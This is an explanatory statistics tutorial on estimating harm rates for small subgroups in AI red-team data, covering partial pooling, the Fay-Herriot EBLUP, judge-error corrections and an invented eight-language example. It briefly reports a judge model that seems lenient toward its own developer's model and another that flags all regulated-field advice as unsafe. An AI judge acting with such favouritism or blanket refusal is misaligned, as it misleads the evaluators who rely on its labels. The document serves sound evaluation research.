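# Estimating harm rates for small subgroups in AI red-team samples: partial pooling, EBLUP and M-quantile methods

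## Why harm rates for small subgroups are hard to estimate

Small area estimation is a branch of survey statistics that produces estimates for groups with few respondents. If a national survey questioned a dozen households in a village, a statistician can estimate the village's average income by combining their answers with data from elsewhere in the survey. AI evaluators face the same shortage of data in red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI model with adversarial prompts to find out where it produces harmful output. A red team can collect hundreds of responses and still have only ten or twenty for a particular language, topic or type of user, which is too few to estimate the harm rate for that subgroup reliably.

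### Red teams, judges and subgroups

Red-teaming exercises differ in their attackers and in how they judge responses. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises, of which 38 relied on human attackers and 190 on automated ones. A judge, either a person or another AI model, then decides which responses are harmful and may give each one a yes/no label or a graded score.

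Model judges are inexpensive but make mistakes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes of two models in ten languages. The model judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese labels, and on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the judge had passed a response that opened with a warning but then supplied the harmful content.

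An evaluator wants to estimate the harm rate, which is the probability that a response is harmful, given a stated population of prompts, method of eliciting responses and definition of harm. These conditions matter because, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out, changing the elicitation procedure or the scoring rule changes the harm rate even when the model stays the same.

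A subgroup is any category for which the evaluator wants a separate harm rate. Survey statisticians call it a "domain" or "small area". The second term is slightly misleading, because *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (Pfeffermann, 2013) notes that the problem is the size of the sample, regardless of the size of the area. The obvious estimate of the harm rate for subgroup i is y_i/n_i, its number of harmful responses divided by its total number of responses. This is called the direct estimate, and it uses only data from that subgroup.

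Subgroups quickly become small when an evaluator divides a sample. The joint test had 251 jailbreaking prompts covering 16 types of attack, an average of about 16 prompts per type.

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) put harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in six languages. On one set of 25 requests, the model gave six unsafe responses in Yoruba (24%) and none in English. The 95% confidence interval (a range built so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the sampling) ran from 11.5% to 43.4% for Yoruba and from 0% to 13.3% for English, so the two overlap. Gaikwad warns against relying on any single percentage and bases his main claim on the five non-English languages combined, which had 35 unsafe responses in 375, compared with 0 in 75 for English. These combined results are decent evidence that the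 model is less safe outside English, but they don't show precisely how unsafe it is in Yoruba.

### Eight invented subgroups

The following data set is a running example. Its letters could stand for eight languages. The counts are invented, and the intervals and probabilities are calculated from them, not taken from a published source.

| Subgroup | Harmful / total | Direct estimate | 95% interval |
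|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| B | 12/120 | 10% | 5.8% to 16.7% |
| C | 4/80 | 5% | 2.0% to 12.2% |
| D | 9/60 | 15% | 8.1% to 26.1% |
| E | 2/40 | 5% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| F | 4/20 | 20% | 8.1% to 41.6% |
| G | 0/12 | 0% | 0% to 24.2% |
| H | 3/10 | 30% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| All | 44/542 | 8.1% | 6.1% to 10.7% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small evaluations. The more familiar error bar, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, has zero width when the observed rate is 0%, so G's harm rate would appear to be known exactly after twelve responses.

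H has the highest observed harm rate, six times A's, but the estimate is based on only ten responses. One more or one fewer harmful response would have changed it by ten percentage points. If H's true rate were 15%, half of what the team observed, a sample of ten would still include three or more harmful responses about 18% of the time.

The result for G is misleading in the other direction. If the model's true harm rate in G were the overall 8.1%, all twelve responses would still be harmless 36% of the time. Even at a true rate of 15%, this would happen 14% of the time. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 299 harmless responses in a row to rule out a harm rate of 1% with less than a 5% risk of a false all-clear.

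The two smallest samples are at the two ends of the ranking because their estimates vary the most. Even if all eight subgroups shared a true rate of 8.1%, the direct estimate would typically miss it by about 1.9 points for a subgroup of 200 responses and by about 8.6 points for a subgroup of 10, so the smallest subgroups would still tend to have the highest and lowest estimates. LibreTexts' *The Small Numbers Fallacy* gives a well-known example from public health. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and sparsely populated, and so are the counties with the highest. Someone who looked at only one end of that list might wrongly attribute the rates to rural life.

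The overall rate of 8.1% is fairly precise, but reporting it alone has two drawbacks. It depends heavily on how the team divided its effort, since A and B supply 59% of the responses, and the plain average of the eight direct estimates is 11.25%. It also hides differences between subgroups that are probably real. At a rate of 8.1%, about five of D's 60 responses would be expected to be harmful, but nine were. A chi-squared test comparing all eight counts with those expected under a single shared rate gives a p-value of about 0.006, which means that differences at least this large would occur in roughly six samples out of a thousand if the rates were equal. The test is only approximate here because the expected counts in G and H are below one. The rates therefore very likely differ, but the direct estimates for the smallest subgroups cannot show by how much.

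### Three kinds of pooling

The analyst can choose how much to pool data across subgroups. With no pooling, the analyst treats the subgroups as unrelated and reports each direct estimate unchanged. With complete pooling, the analyst assumes that all the subgroups have the same rate, here 8.1%. With partial pooling, each subgroup has its own rate, but the data from all the subgroups inform every estimate. In practice, each estimate is a weighted average of the subgroup's direct estimate and a synthetic estimate, which is the rate that a model fitted to all the subgroups predicts for that subgroup. In the simplest model, the synthetic estimate is the overall rate.

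The documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, illustrates the three approaches by using the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players in 1970 to predict how each would do in the rest of the season. The three players with the best early records did worse afterwards, and the three with the worst did better. Roberto Clemente, the leader, got hits in 40% of his first 45 attempts and 35% afterwards. Using each player's early record as his estimate therefore spread the estimates too widely. Using the overall average of 27% for everyone would have ignored the fact that some players are better than others, since Clemente stayed well above that average.

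How far to pool depends on two kinds of error. Imagine repeating the red-team exercise many times on the same model. The bias of an estimate is the gap between its average over those repetitions and the true rate. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average, in other words how much it jumps about from one repetition to the next. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, and it combines the two:

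mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a subgroup has a true harm rate of 15% in a data set whose overall rate is 8.1%. The direct estimate is unbiased, but with ten responses its standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 10), or 11.3 percentage points. The overall rate is treated as fixed because it varies little, but as an estimate for this subgroup it is biased, at 6.9 points too low. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the typical size of the error, for these two estimates and for two mixtures of them.

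| Estimate | 10 responses | 60 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate only | 11.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Three quarters direct, one quarter overall | 8.6 points | 3.9 points |
| One quarter direct, three quarters overall | 5.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Overall rate only | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |

With ten responses from a subgroup, the overall harm rate is a better estimate of the subgroup's rate than the subgroup's own data alone, and a weighted average of the two that favors the overall rate is better still. With sixty responses, the best of the four estimates gives most of the weight to the subgroup's own data.

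Pooling reduces error across a set of subgroups taken together, but it can increase the error for a subgroup whose true rate is unusual, which is the kind a red team is looking for. If a subgroup's true rate were 30%, for example, the mixture with one-quarter weight on the direct estimate would be off by 16.8 points with ten responses, compared with 14.5 for the direct estimate alone.

An evaluator cannot determine the best weight from such a table, because the true rate is unknown. Pfeffermann believes the bias of a synthetic estimate usually cannot be judged accurately enough for a single area, and describes the common practice of increasing the weight on the direct estimate as the sample size grows. The empirical best linear unbiased predictor (EBLUP) sets the weight more systematically, by comparing the sampling variance of each direct estimate with the estimated variation in true rates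 between subgroups.

### Where the methods came from

The best-known model in the field grew out of a US programme that shared federal revenue with local governments. In the 1970s Congress wanted figures on population and income per head for every local government in the programme. Fay (2024) recalls in *The Area-Level Model* that for places of fewer than 500 people, the Census Bureau had been using the income figure of the surrounding county, which amounts to complete pooling within the county. In 1979 Fay and his colleague Roger Herriot replaced that figure with a compromise between each place's own census sample and a prediction from data such as tax records and housing values. In the 1980s, statisticians working with the US Department of Agriculture used satellite images to improve estimates of crop areas in counties where surveys reached few farms. More recently, the Australian Bureau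 of Statistics has been considering a descendant of the 1979 model for labour force figures, which include local unemployment.

Statistical offices often face this problem because of how they plan surveys. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, explain that an office typically designs a survey to reach a certain accuracy for a state, then has to produce county figures from the same data because it can't afford to collect more. An evaluator is in much the same position when the budget covers only enough data for a usable overall harm rate and someone then asks for the rate in Swahili.

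One option is to publish nothing for small groups. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren, withholds results for any group with fewer than 62 pupils in the sample. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) criticise this rule in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* because it disproportionately affects historically underrepresented groups. In the running example, the rule would leave only A, B and C, omitting the three subgroups with the highest observed rates, D, F and H.

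The parallel is limited because a statistical office normally draws its sample at random from a known population, whereas a red team chooses its attacks. Pooling cannot correct any bias that comes from that choice.

### Random effects and mixed models

To pool partially, one needs a model of how the subgroups relate to one another. The simplest splits each observed rate into three parts:

observed rate in subgroup i = μ + u_i + e_i

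Here μ is the general level, u_i is the difference between this subgroup's true rate and that level, and e_i is the sampling error, which depends on which responses the team happened to collect. The model treats the eight values u_1 to u_8 as random effects, meaning draws from a single distribution, here with mean zero. The analyst estimates the variance of that distribution, called the between-subgroup variance, from the data. The analyst can use the sample sizes to work out roughly how much the direct estimates should vary through sampling error alone, and any variation beyond that suggests real differences between subgroups. The model reduces to complete pooling when the between-subgroup variance is zero and approaches no pooling as that variance grows without limit.

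Calling the subgroup effects "random" means assuming that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no particular reason to expect a higher rate in H than in C. It doesn't mean that the eight languages were chosen at random. If the evaluator does have such a reason, for example that the developers trained the AI model on far less text in H, the evaluator can add the amount of training text to the statistical model as a predictor, with one coefficient that applies to every subgroup. Such a coefficient is a fixed effect, and a model that contains both kinds of effect is a mixed model.

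Mixed models are already used on red-team data. Feffer and colleagues fitted one to 22,500 simulated attacks to learn which properties of the attackers' instructions, such as their length, predict how often the attacks succeed. That is a different task from estimating a harm rate for each small subgroup.

Two other papers come closer to that task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses partial pooling to stabilize reliability estimates for subdomains with few observations. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, directly apply the Fay-Herriot model to benchmark accuracy by task type and user satisfaction by conversation type. Neither paper estimates harm rates from red teaming, but methods for estimating the rate of correct answers need little change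 to estimate the rate of harmful ones.

Applying M-quantile models to AI red-team data is a bigger step. These models omit the random effect and limit the influence of extreme observations on the estimates. *Small Area Estimation with Linked Data* (2019) traces their use for small areas to Ray Chambers and Nikos Tzavidis in 2006, and survey statisticians have developed them since. A targeted search of preprints found no M-quantile analysis of AI red-team data. The later sections on M-quantile estimates therefore apply a survey method to a new use, and the evidence for its performance comes from surveys and simulations.

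## Defining the rate, the trial and the harm label

Pooling adjusts the estimate for one subgroup using data from the others, which makes sense only if all the rates measure the same thing. An evaluator first has to settle what the harm rate refers to, what counts as one trial and who decides whether a response is harmful. If any of these varies between subgroups, this will look like a difference in the AI model's behaviour, and collecting more data will make that difference look more certain.

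### The harm rate as a probability

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out when evaluators can meaningfully compare attack success rates, the shares of attacks that a judge marks as successful. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which the evaluator should define first. They call this definition a probabilistic threat model, and it has three components. The success criteria specify which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution specifies the population of harmful requests and how often each occurs. The conditions cover whatever else affects the outcome, such as the attacker's resources and information.

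For a single attempt, the harm rate is then

p = Pr[s(R; P) = 1], with P drawn from the goal distribution

where P is a request, R is the model's response, and s equals 1 if the response meets the success criteria and 0 otherwise. For subgroup H in the running example, p might be the probability that the model, at its default settings, gives usable instructions on the first attempt when it receives a random request from a fixed list translated into language H. The evaluator can't observe s directly and has to rely on a judge's attempt to apply the criteria. The prompts, too, are only a stand-in for the goal distribution, and may differ a good deal from what real users ask.

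Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for any comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that the observed rates accurately measure those probabilities. A drug trial that compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

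A gap in harm rates between two categories may come from the prompts rather than the system, because prompt writers rarely check that the requests in one category are as difficult a test as those in another. The comparison is sounder if each category's prompts match the mix of harmful requests that a deployed system receives, since the rates then describe how often the system complies in practice.

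Languages are easier to compare because a team can translate the same prompts into each one, but the success criteria can shift in the process. Vij and colleagues report that, in the joint test by government institutes, the Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses under Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about *The Waste Land* meant to test for copyright violations no longer did.

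Measurement validity can fail within a single small category. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts about political activities from a published set of 160, for which the set's creators had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's usage policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. An evaluator would want to pool a category this small, but pooling would not correct the labels on acceptable answers that the judge had counted as harmful.

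### One attempt or the best of many

Published success rates also differ in how many attempts they cover. A one-shot rate is the probability that a single response is harmful. A best-of-K rate is the probability that at least one of K responses to the same request is harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The original researchers had sampled 392 responses per request for the first method and picked out the most promising, but had generated only one for the second. If a request has a 1% chance of producing harm on each attempt, 392 independent attempts will produce it at least once 98% of the time. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small older model, 50 times each at a setting that makes responses more random.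 For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The set's creators had reported 31% for a single attempt, although with a different judge.

Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded, rise similarly with the number of attempts. VentureBeat's *anthropic vs openai red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that adaptive attacks on the model in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

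An evaluator can't convert between one-shot and best-of-k rates without knowing how the chance of harm varies between requests. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual figures are lower, probably because some targets were much easier than others. As an extreme example, suppose two subgroups both have a one-shot rate of 5%. In the first, every request has an independent 5% chance of producing harm on each attempt, so the best-of-ten rate is 40%. In the second, one request in twenty always produces harm and the rest never do, so the best-of-ten rate is still 5%.

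Suppose a red team had one-shot rates for six languages and best-of-ten rates for the other two. The best-of-ten rates would probably stand out, and a pooling model fitted to all eight languages would overestimate how much the true rates vary. It would then pool too little, even for the six languages with comparable rates. The team can avoid this by logging every response and later calculating the same kind of rate for every subgroup.

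### What counts as a trial

The precision of a rate depends on the number of independent trials, which may be far smaller than the number of responses. Kaur distinguishes prompts, campaigns and replications as possible units. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, because the probes depend on one another. To run a second trial, the team has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their evidence is to count adaptive probes as separate trials.

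Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 illustrates the difference between a harm rate per prompt and a harm rate per response. Four of 328 test prompts led to a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt (exact 95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, but it can't be recovered from the model card.

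Several responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other. The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation, ρ. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, explain it by splitting the variance of the results into a part between prompts, because some are harder than others, and a part within prompts, because the model is inconsistent. The correlation is the share that lies between prompts. At ρ = 1, all the responses to a prompt have the same outcome and the repeats add nothing. At ρ = 0, a repeat is as informative as a new prompt. With m responses per prompt and n responses in total,

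design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated rate. With ten responses per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, which nearly halves the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which concerns when language models name particular people, gives a worked case with 20 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

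The intervals in the running example assume independent responses. If A's 200 responses had come from 40 prompts, five from each, the same correlation of 0.258 would reduce the effective sample size to 98. H's ten responses would be worth about five independent ones if they came from two prompts. An analyst who ignored this would enter sampling variances half their proper size, so pooling would give too much weight to each subgroup's own data.

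Paraphrases and prompts built from one template form clusters too. Kaur treats the effective sample size as a first approximation and recommends that interval calculations use a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of harm varies from cluster to cluster. (Multilevel models of the individual responses are another way to handle the repetition.)

The design effect correction can also overstate the uncertainty of a comparison. When several models receive the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty affect all the models and partly cancel out of the comparison, so *Who Gets Named* does not apply the design effect there. The same should hold for languages when every language gets a translation of the same prompts. Each language's rate still needs the correction, but differences between languages are more precise than the separate rates suggest.

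### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge adds errors of its own. Its sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it flags a response that really is harmful. Its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it passes a response that really is harmless. If the true harm rate is p, the judge correctly flags a share Se × p of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Together these make up the rate that the evaluator sees:

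observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

When harm is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce most of a judge's flags. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the model's true harm rate is 2%, the observed rate is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge would flag 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

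Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges:

corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here it gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2%. If the same judge had labelled the running example, the correction would lower the overall rate from 8.1% to 3.7%. A, C and E, all observed at 5%, would fall to zero, because the judge would flag 5% of responses even if none were harmful. H would barely change, from 30% to 29.4%, and G would come out at −5.9%, an impossible rate.

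The correction makes the estimate less precise. The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by it magnifies the sampling error, and the evaluator also has to estimate Se and Sp from a calibration set, which is a set of responses that people have labelled as well. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance:

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/c₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/c₁] / J²

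Here o is the observed rate, n is the number of responses that only the judge has labelled, and c₀ and c₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the calibration set.

Suppose the judge labels 542 responses, as in the running example, and people label another 200 chosen at random, of which about 196 are harmless and four harmful. At a true rate of 2%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of roughly 2.2 percentage points. Even unlimited judge labels would only reduce it to 1.8, because the judge's specificity would still be uncertain. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.0, so in this case using the judge and the correction makes the estimate less precise.

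Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, uses the same labels differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the version called PPI++:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the human-labelled ones)

The analyst chooses λ to make the variance small. At λ = 0 the method uses only the human labels, so a well-chosen λ should not do much worse than that. In the example, the best λ is about 0.2, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points, slightly lower than with human labels alone.

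Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it stays unbiased when the calibration and test sets contain different mixes of harmful and harmless responses, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. A team can therefore reuse old labels. Fiedler found that PPI++ works better with weak judges, although it generally needs fresh labels for each model tested. For small subgroups the choice may not matter much, since G and H have only 22 responses between them and a person can label them all.

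Human labels are especially important for a subgroup like G, with no observed harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that handle transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. A rate of 0% from such a judge doesn't limit how high the true rate could be. If all twelve responses in G were harmful and the judge had a one-in-five chance of catching each, it would pass the whole set 7% of the time.

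Asking the same judge to rate an item again doesn't help much either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one judge were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes.

Given these problems, reporting the raw rate alongside any corrected one seems sensible. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within agreed limits. Although its judge flags too many violations, it reports the uncorrected rate and a lower bound from mechanical checks as its main results, and the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis.

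### When the judge's errors differ by subgroup

A judge that had the same error rates in every subgroup would distort the level of the harm rates but would usually keep their order. Suppose two languages both have a true rate of 2%, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 in one and 0.85 in the other. With a sensitivity of 0.90 in both, the observed rates are 6.7% and 16.5%. An analyst who pools these rates will count the ten-point gap as between-subgroup variance, although it comes entirely from the judge, and as the samples grow the pooled estimates will move closer to the incorrect observed rates. Judge errors can also hide a real difference. With no false alarms, a true rate of 10% with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a true rate of 20% with a sensitivity of 0.45 both produce an observed rate of 9%.

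Checking the judge's overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected observed rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successes on the first system and 90% on the second, and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first and 30% on the second.

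There is good evidence that judges' errors vary in this way. In the joint test, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 15.0% of labels in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 6.7% in Korean. A correction requires separate figures for missed harms and false alarms, which these percentages combine. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports them separately for South Asian languages. In a sample of 400 responses, the judge missed 33 harmful ones and raised 15 false alarms, so it understated harm by 4.5 percentage points in that sample.

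*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) compared six model judges and found them more reliable on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give it at all. An evaluator can only resolve this disagreement about the success criteria by deciding what counts as harm. The judges also changed some verdicts when the researchers translated the responses into other languages, even though the content was meant to stay the same.

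The judge's error rate can differ between subgroups, but small subgroups rarely have enough human labels for a separate correction. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which examines AI recommendations, not harm, reports judge error rates of 2.3% for films, 7.5% for local businesses and 21.8% for Amazon products. These errors were of the same order of magnitude as the rates being measured. For films, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

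Sharing one correction across all the subgroups avoids such unstable estimates but assumes that the judge is equally accurate in each subgroup. Fiedler tested this assumption for comparisons between models. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. In simulations with a gap of about that size, the shared correction gave results further from the truth than the raw rates did. In tests on real exam questions, it could rank the worse model higher with high confidence. The same could happen when comparing two languages.

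An evaluator without human labels can still see how much the results depend on the choice of judge. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four AI agents on 250 scenarios each and had two models judge every result. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that each judge found harmful, that both found harmful, and on which they disagreed.

| Model under test | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Claude Opus 5 | Both judges | Judges disagreed |
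|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.6 | 16.4 | 7.6 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.4 | 28.8 | 18.0 | 15.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.6 | 52.8 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.6 | 46.0 | 19.6 | 30.4 |

The judges disagreed on 15.2% to 30.4% of the scenarios, depending on the model under test. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 17.2 points under one judge and 1.2 under the other. Each judge was relatively lenient towards the model from its own developer, which could be favouritism, though four models are too few to tell. Jung and colleagues use the stricter rule, which requires both judges to agree, for their main results. They note that the comparison measures sensitivity to the choice of judge and doesn't show which judge is right.

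### Choosing subgroups before seeing the results

A red team can divide its data in many ways, and some divisions will produce an alarming subgroup by chance. If the true harm rate is 5% everywhere and the team looks at 40 separate subgroups of 20 responses each, there is a 47% chance that at least one subgroup will have an observed rate of 20% or more. Pooling all 40 would pull that subgroup's estimate towards the rest. But if the team reports only the subgroup that looks alarming, or draws the boundaries around a cluster of harmful responses, the pooling model cannot correct for how the subgroup was chosen.

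Kaur recommends that evaluators register their harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. The categories should depend only on what evaluators know before the model responds, such as the language or topic of the prompt. "Responses that begin with a warning" would be a poor subgroup, because it depends on the model's behaviour. The plan should also say which small categories will be merged. In the joint test, Vij and colleagues combined sets of 100, 36 and 12 prompts into a single privacy category, so they did not have to estimate a separate rate from only 12 prompts. If evaluators notice an unexpected pattern afterwards, they can define a new subgroup and collect fresh responses for it, excluding those that suggested the pattern.

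## Pooling subgroup rates with the EBLUP

Once the subgroup rates measure the same thing, an evaluator can decide how much weight to give each subgroup's own data. The EBLUP sets that weight using a model of the subgroup rates. For subgroup totals, this is usually the Fay-Herriot model of 1979.

### The Fay-Herriot model

Write p_i for the direct estimate y_i/n_i and θ_i for the true harm rate in subgroup i. The model has two lines:

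p_i = θ_i + e_i

θ_i = x_i′β + u_i

This is the random-effects model from the first section, with the general level μ replaced by x_i′β, a regression prediction based on known facts about the subgroup. The sampling error e_i has mean zero and sampling variance D_i, and the subgroup effect u_i has mean zero and between-subgroup variance A. Without predictors, x_i′β is μ, and the calculations below all use this version. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) points out that the model is the "eight schools" example that many textbooks use to introduce hierarchical models.

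The analyst must supply D_i from outside the model. Each subgroup contributes only one number, p_i, with variance A + D_i around μ, and Datta and Ghosh note that such data cannot separate the two parts. If the analyst understates D_i, the model will treat some sampling noise as real differences between subgroups and pool too little.

### Deriving the shrinkage weight

Suppose for the moment that the evaluator knows μ and A, and mixes the direct estimate and the mean in proportions γ and 1 − γ. Since p_i = θ_i + e_i and μ = θ_i − u_i, the error of the mixture is

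γp_i + (1 − γ)μ − θ_i = γe_i − (1 − γ)u_i

The first term on the right is the sampling noise that comes in with the subgroup's own data. The second is the part of the subgroup's real difference that the mean leaves out. The model assumes that the two are uncorrelated, so squaring and averaging gives

mean squared error = γ²D_i + (1 − γ)²A

The derivative with respect to γ is 2γD_i − 2(1 − γ)A. Setting it to zero gives the shrinkage weight:

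γ_i = A / (A + D_i)

The weight is one half when the two variances are equal. It approaches 1 as the sample grows and D_i shrinks, and approaches 0 as the true rates become more alike. The mean squared error is γ_i × D_i, so a subgroup with a weight of one half has half the mean squared error of its direct estimate. In practice the error is larger, because the evaluator must also estimate μ and A.

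The best estimate of μ is a weighted average of the direct estimates, with weights proportional to 1/(A + D_i). When A is zero, every response gets the same weight, so the estimate is the overall rate. When A is very large, every subgroup gets the same weight.

### What the name means

The words in "empirical best linear unbiased predictor" are easiest to explain from the end.

Statisticians call the result a predictor because the model treats θ_i as random, and by convention they use "estimator" only for fixed quantities. The term doesn't imply a forecast here, since θ_i already exists.

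The predictor is unbiased only in the sense that its errors average zero across all the subgroups the model could generate. Pfeffermann points out that it is biased once u_i is held fixed, which is the case when an evaluator wants to know about Yoruba in particular. A subgroup with an unusually high true rate will, on average, get an estimate that is too low.

The predictor is linear because it is a weighted sum of the direct estimates. It is best because no other linear unbiased predictor has a smaller mean squared error. Datta and Ghosh prove this for equal sampling variances. Their proof uses only the means and variances, so it doesn't require the rates to be normally distributed. If the errors and subgroup effects are normal, the predictor is also the best of all unbiased predictors, including nonlinear ones.

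All of this applies to the BLUP, which needs the true value of A. The empirical version, the EBLUP, uses an estimate of A instead, so its weights depend on the same data they multiply. This makes it nonlinear, and the proof of optimality no longer strictly applies. The difference hardly matters with hundreds of subgroups but is considerable with eight.

### The running example

For the eight invented subgroups, a simple choice is to calculate every sampling variance at the overall harm rate of 8.1%:

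D_i = 0.081 × 0.919 / n_i = 0.0746 / n_i

This gives 0.00037 for A, with its 200 responses, and 0.0075 for H, with ten. To estimate A (the variance, as opposed to the subgroup of the same name), Fay and Herriot solve an equation that compares the observed scatter with the scatter that the model expects. For m subgroups and no predictors it is

Σ (p_i − μ)² / (A + D_i) = m − 1

If A is right, each squared deviation should average about A + D_i, so each ratio should average about one. The total is m − 1 because estimating μ from the same data uses one degree of freedom. The left-hand side falls as A rises, so the analyst can find the solution by trial, recalculating μ each time. At A = 0 the left-hand side is 19.8, which is the chi-squared statistic behind the p-value of 0.006 reported earlier. This is well above the target of 7, so the rates vary more than sampling error would explain. At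 A = 0.01 the left-hand side is 4.5, which is too low. The solution is A = 0.0049, with μ = 10.1%. The square root of A is 0.070, so under the model, true harm rates typically differ from the mean by an estimated seven percentage points or so.

| Subgroup | Harmful / total | Direct estimate | Weight on direct estimate | EBLUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/200 | 5% | 0.93 | 5.4% |
| B | 12/120 | 10% | 0.89 | 10.0% |
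| C | 4/80 | 5% | 0.84 | 5.8% |
| D | 9/60 | 15% | 0.80 | 14.0% |
| E | 2/40 | 5% | 0.72 | 6.4% |
| F | 4/20 | 20% | 0.57 | 15.7% |
| G | 0/12 | 0% | 0.44 | 5.7% |
| H | 3/10 | 30% | 0.39 | 18.0% |

The estimates for the large subgroups barely change. H falls from 30% to 18.0%, and G rises from 0% to 5.7%, which seems more believable for a model that has produced harm in every other language. A ninth language with no responses would get the synthetic estimate, 10.1%.

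Because D_i is 0.0746/n_i, the weight on a subgroup's own rate is n_i/(n_i + 15.3), where 15.3 is 0.0746 divided by A. Pooling therefore works like adding about 15 imaginary responses to each subgroup, with harm at the mean rate of 10.1%. For H, this gives an estimate of (3 + 15.3 × 0.101) / (10 + 15.3), or 18.0%. The added responses outnumber the real ones in a sample of ten but have little effect on a sample of 200.

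Pooling here also leaves the total number of harmful responses unchanged. Multiplying each EBLUP by its sample size and adding the results gives 44, the number the team observed. This happens because every D_i is the same constant divided by n_i.

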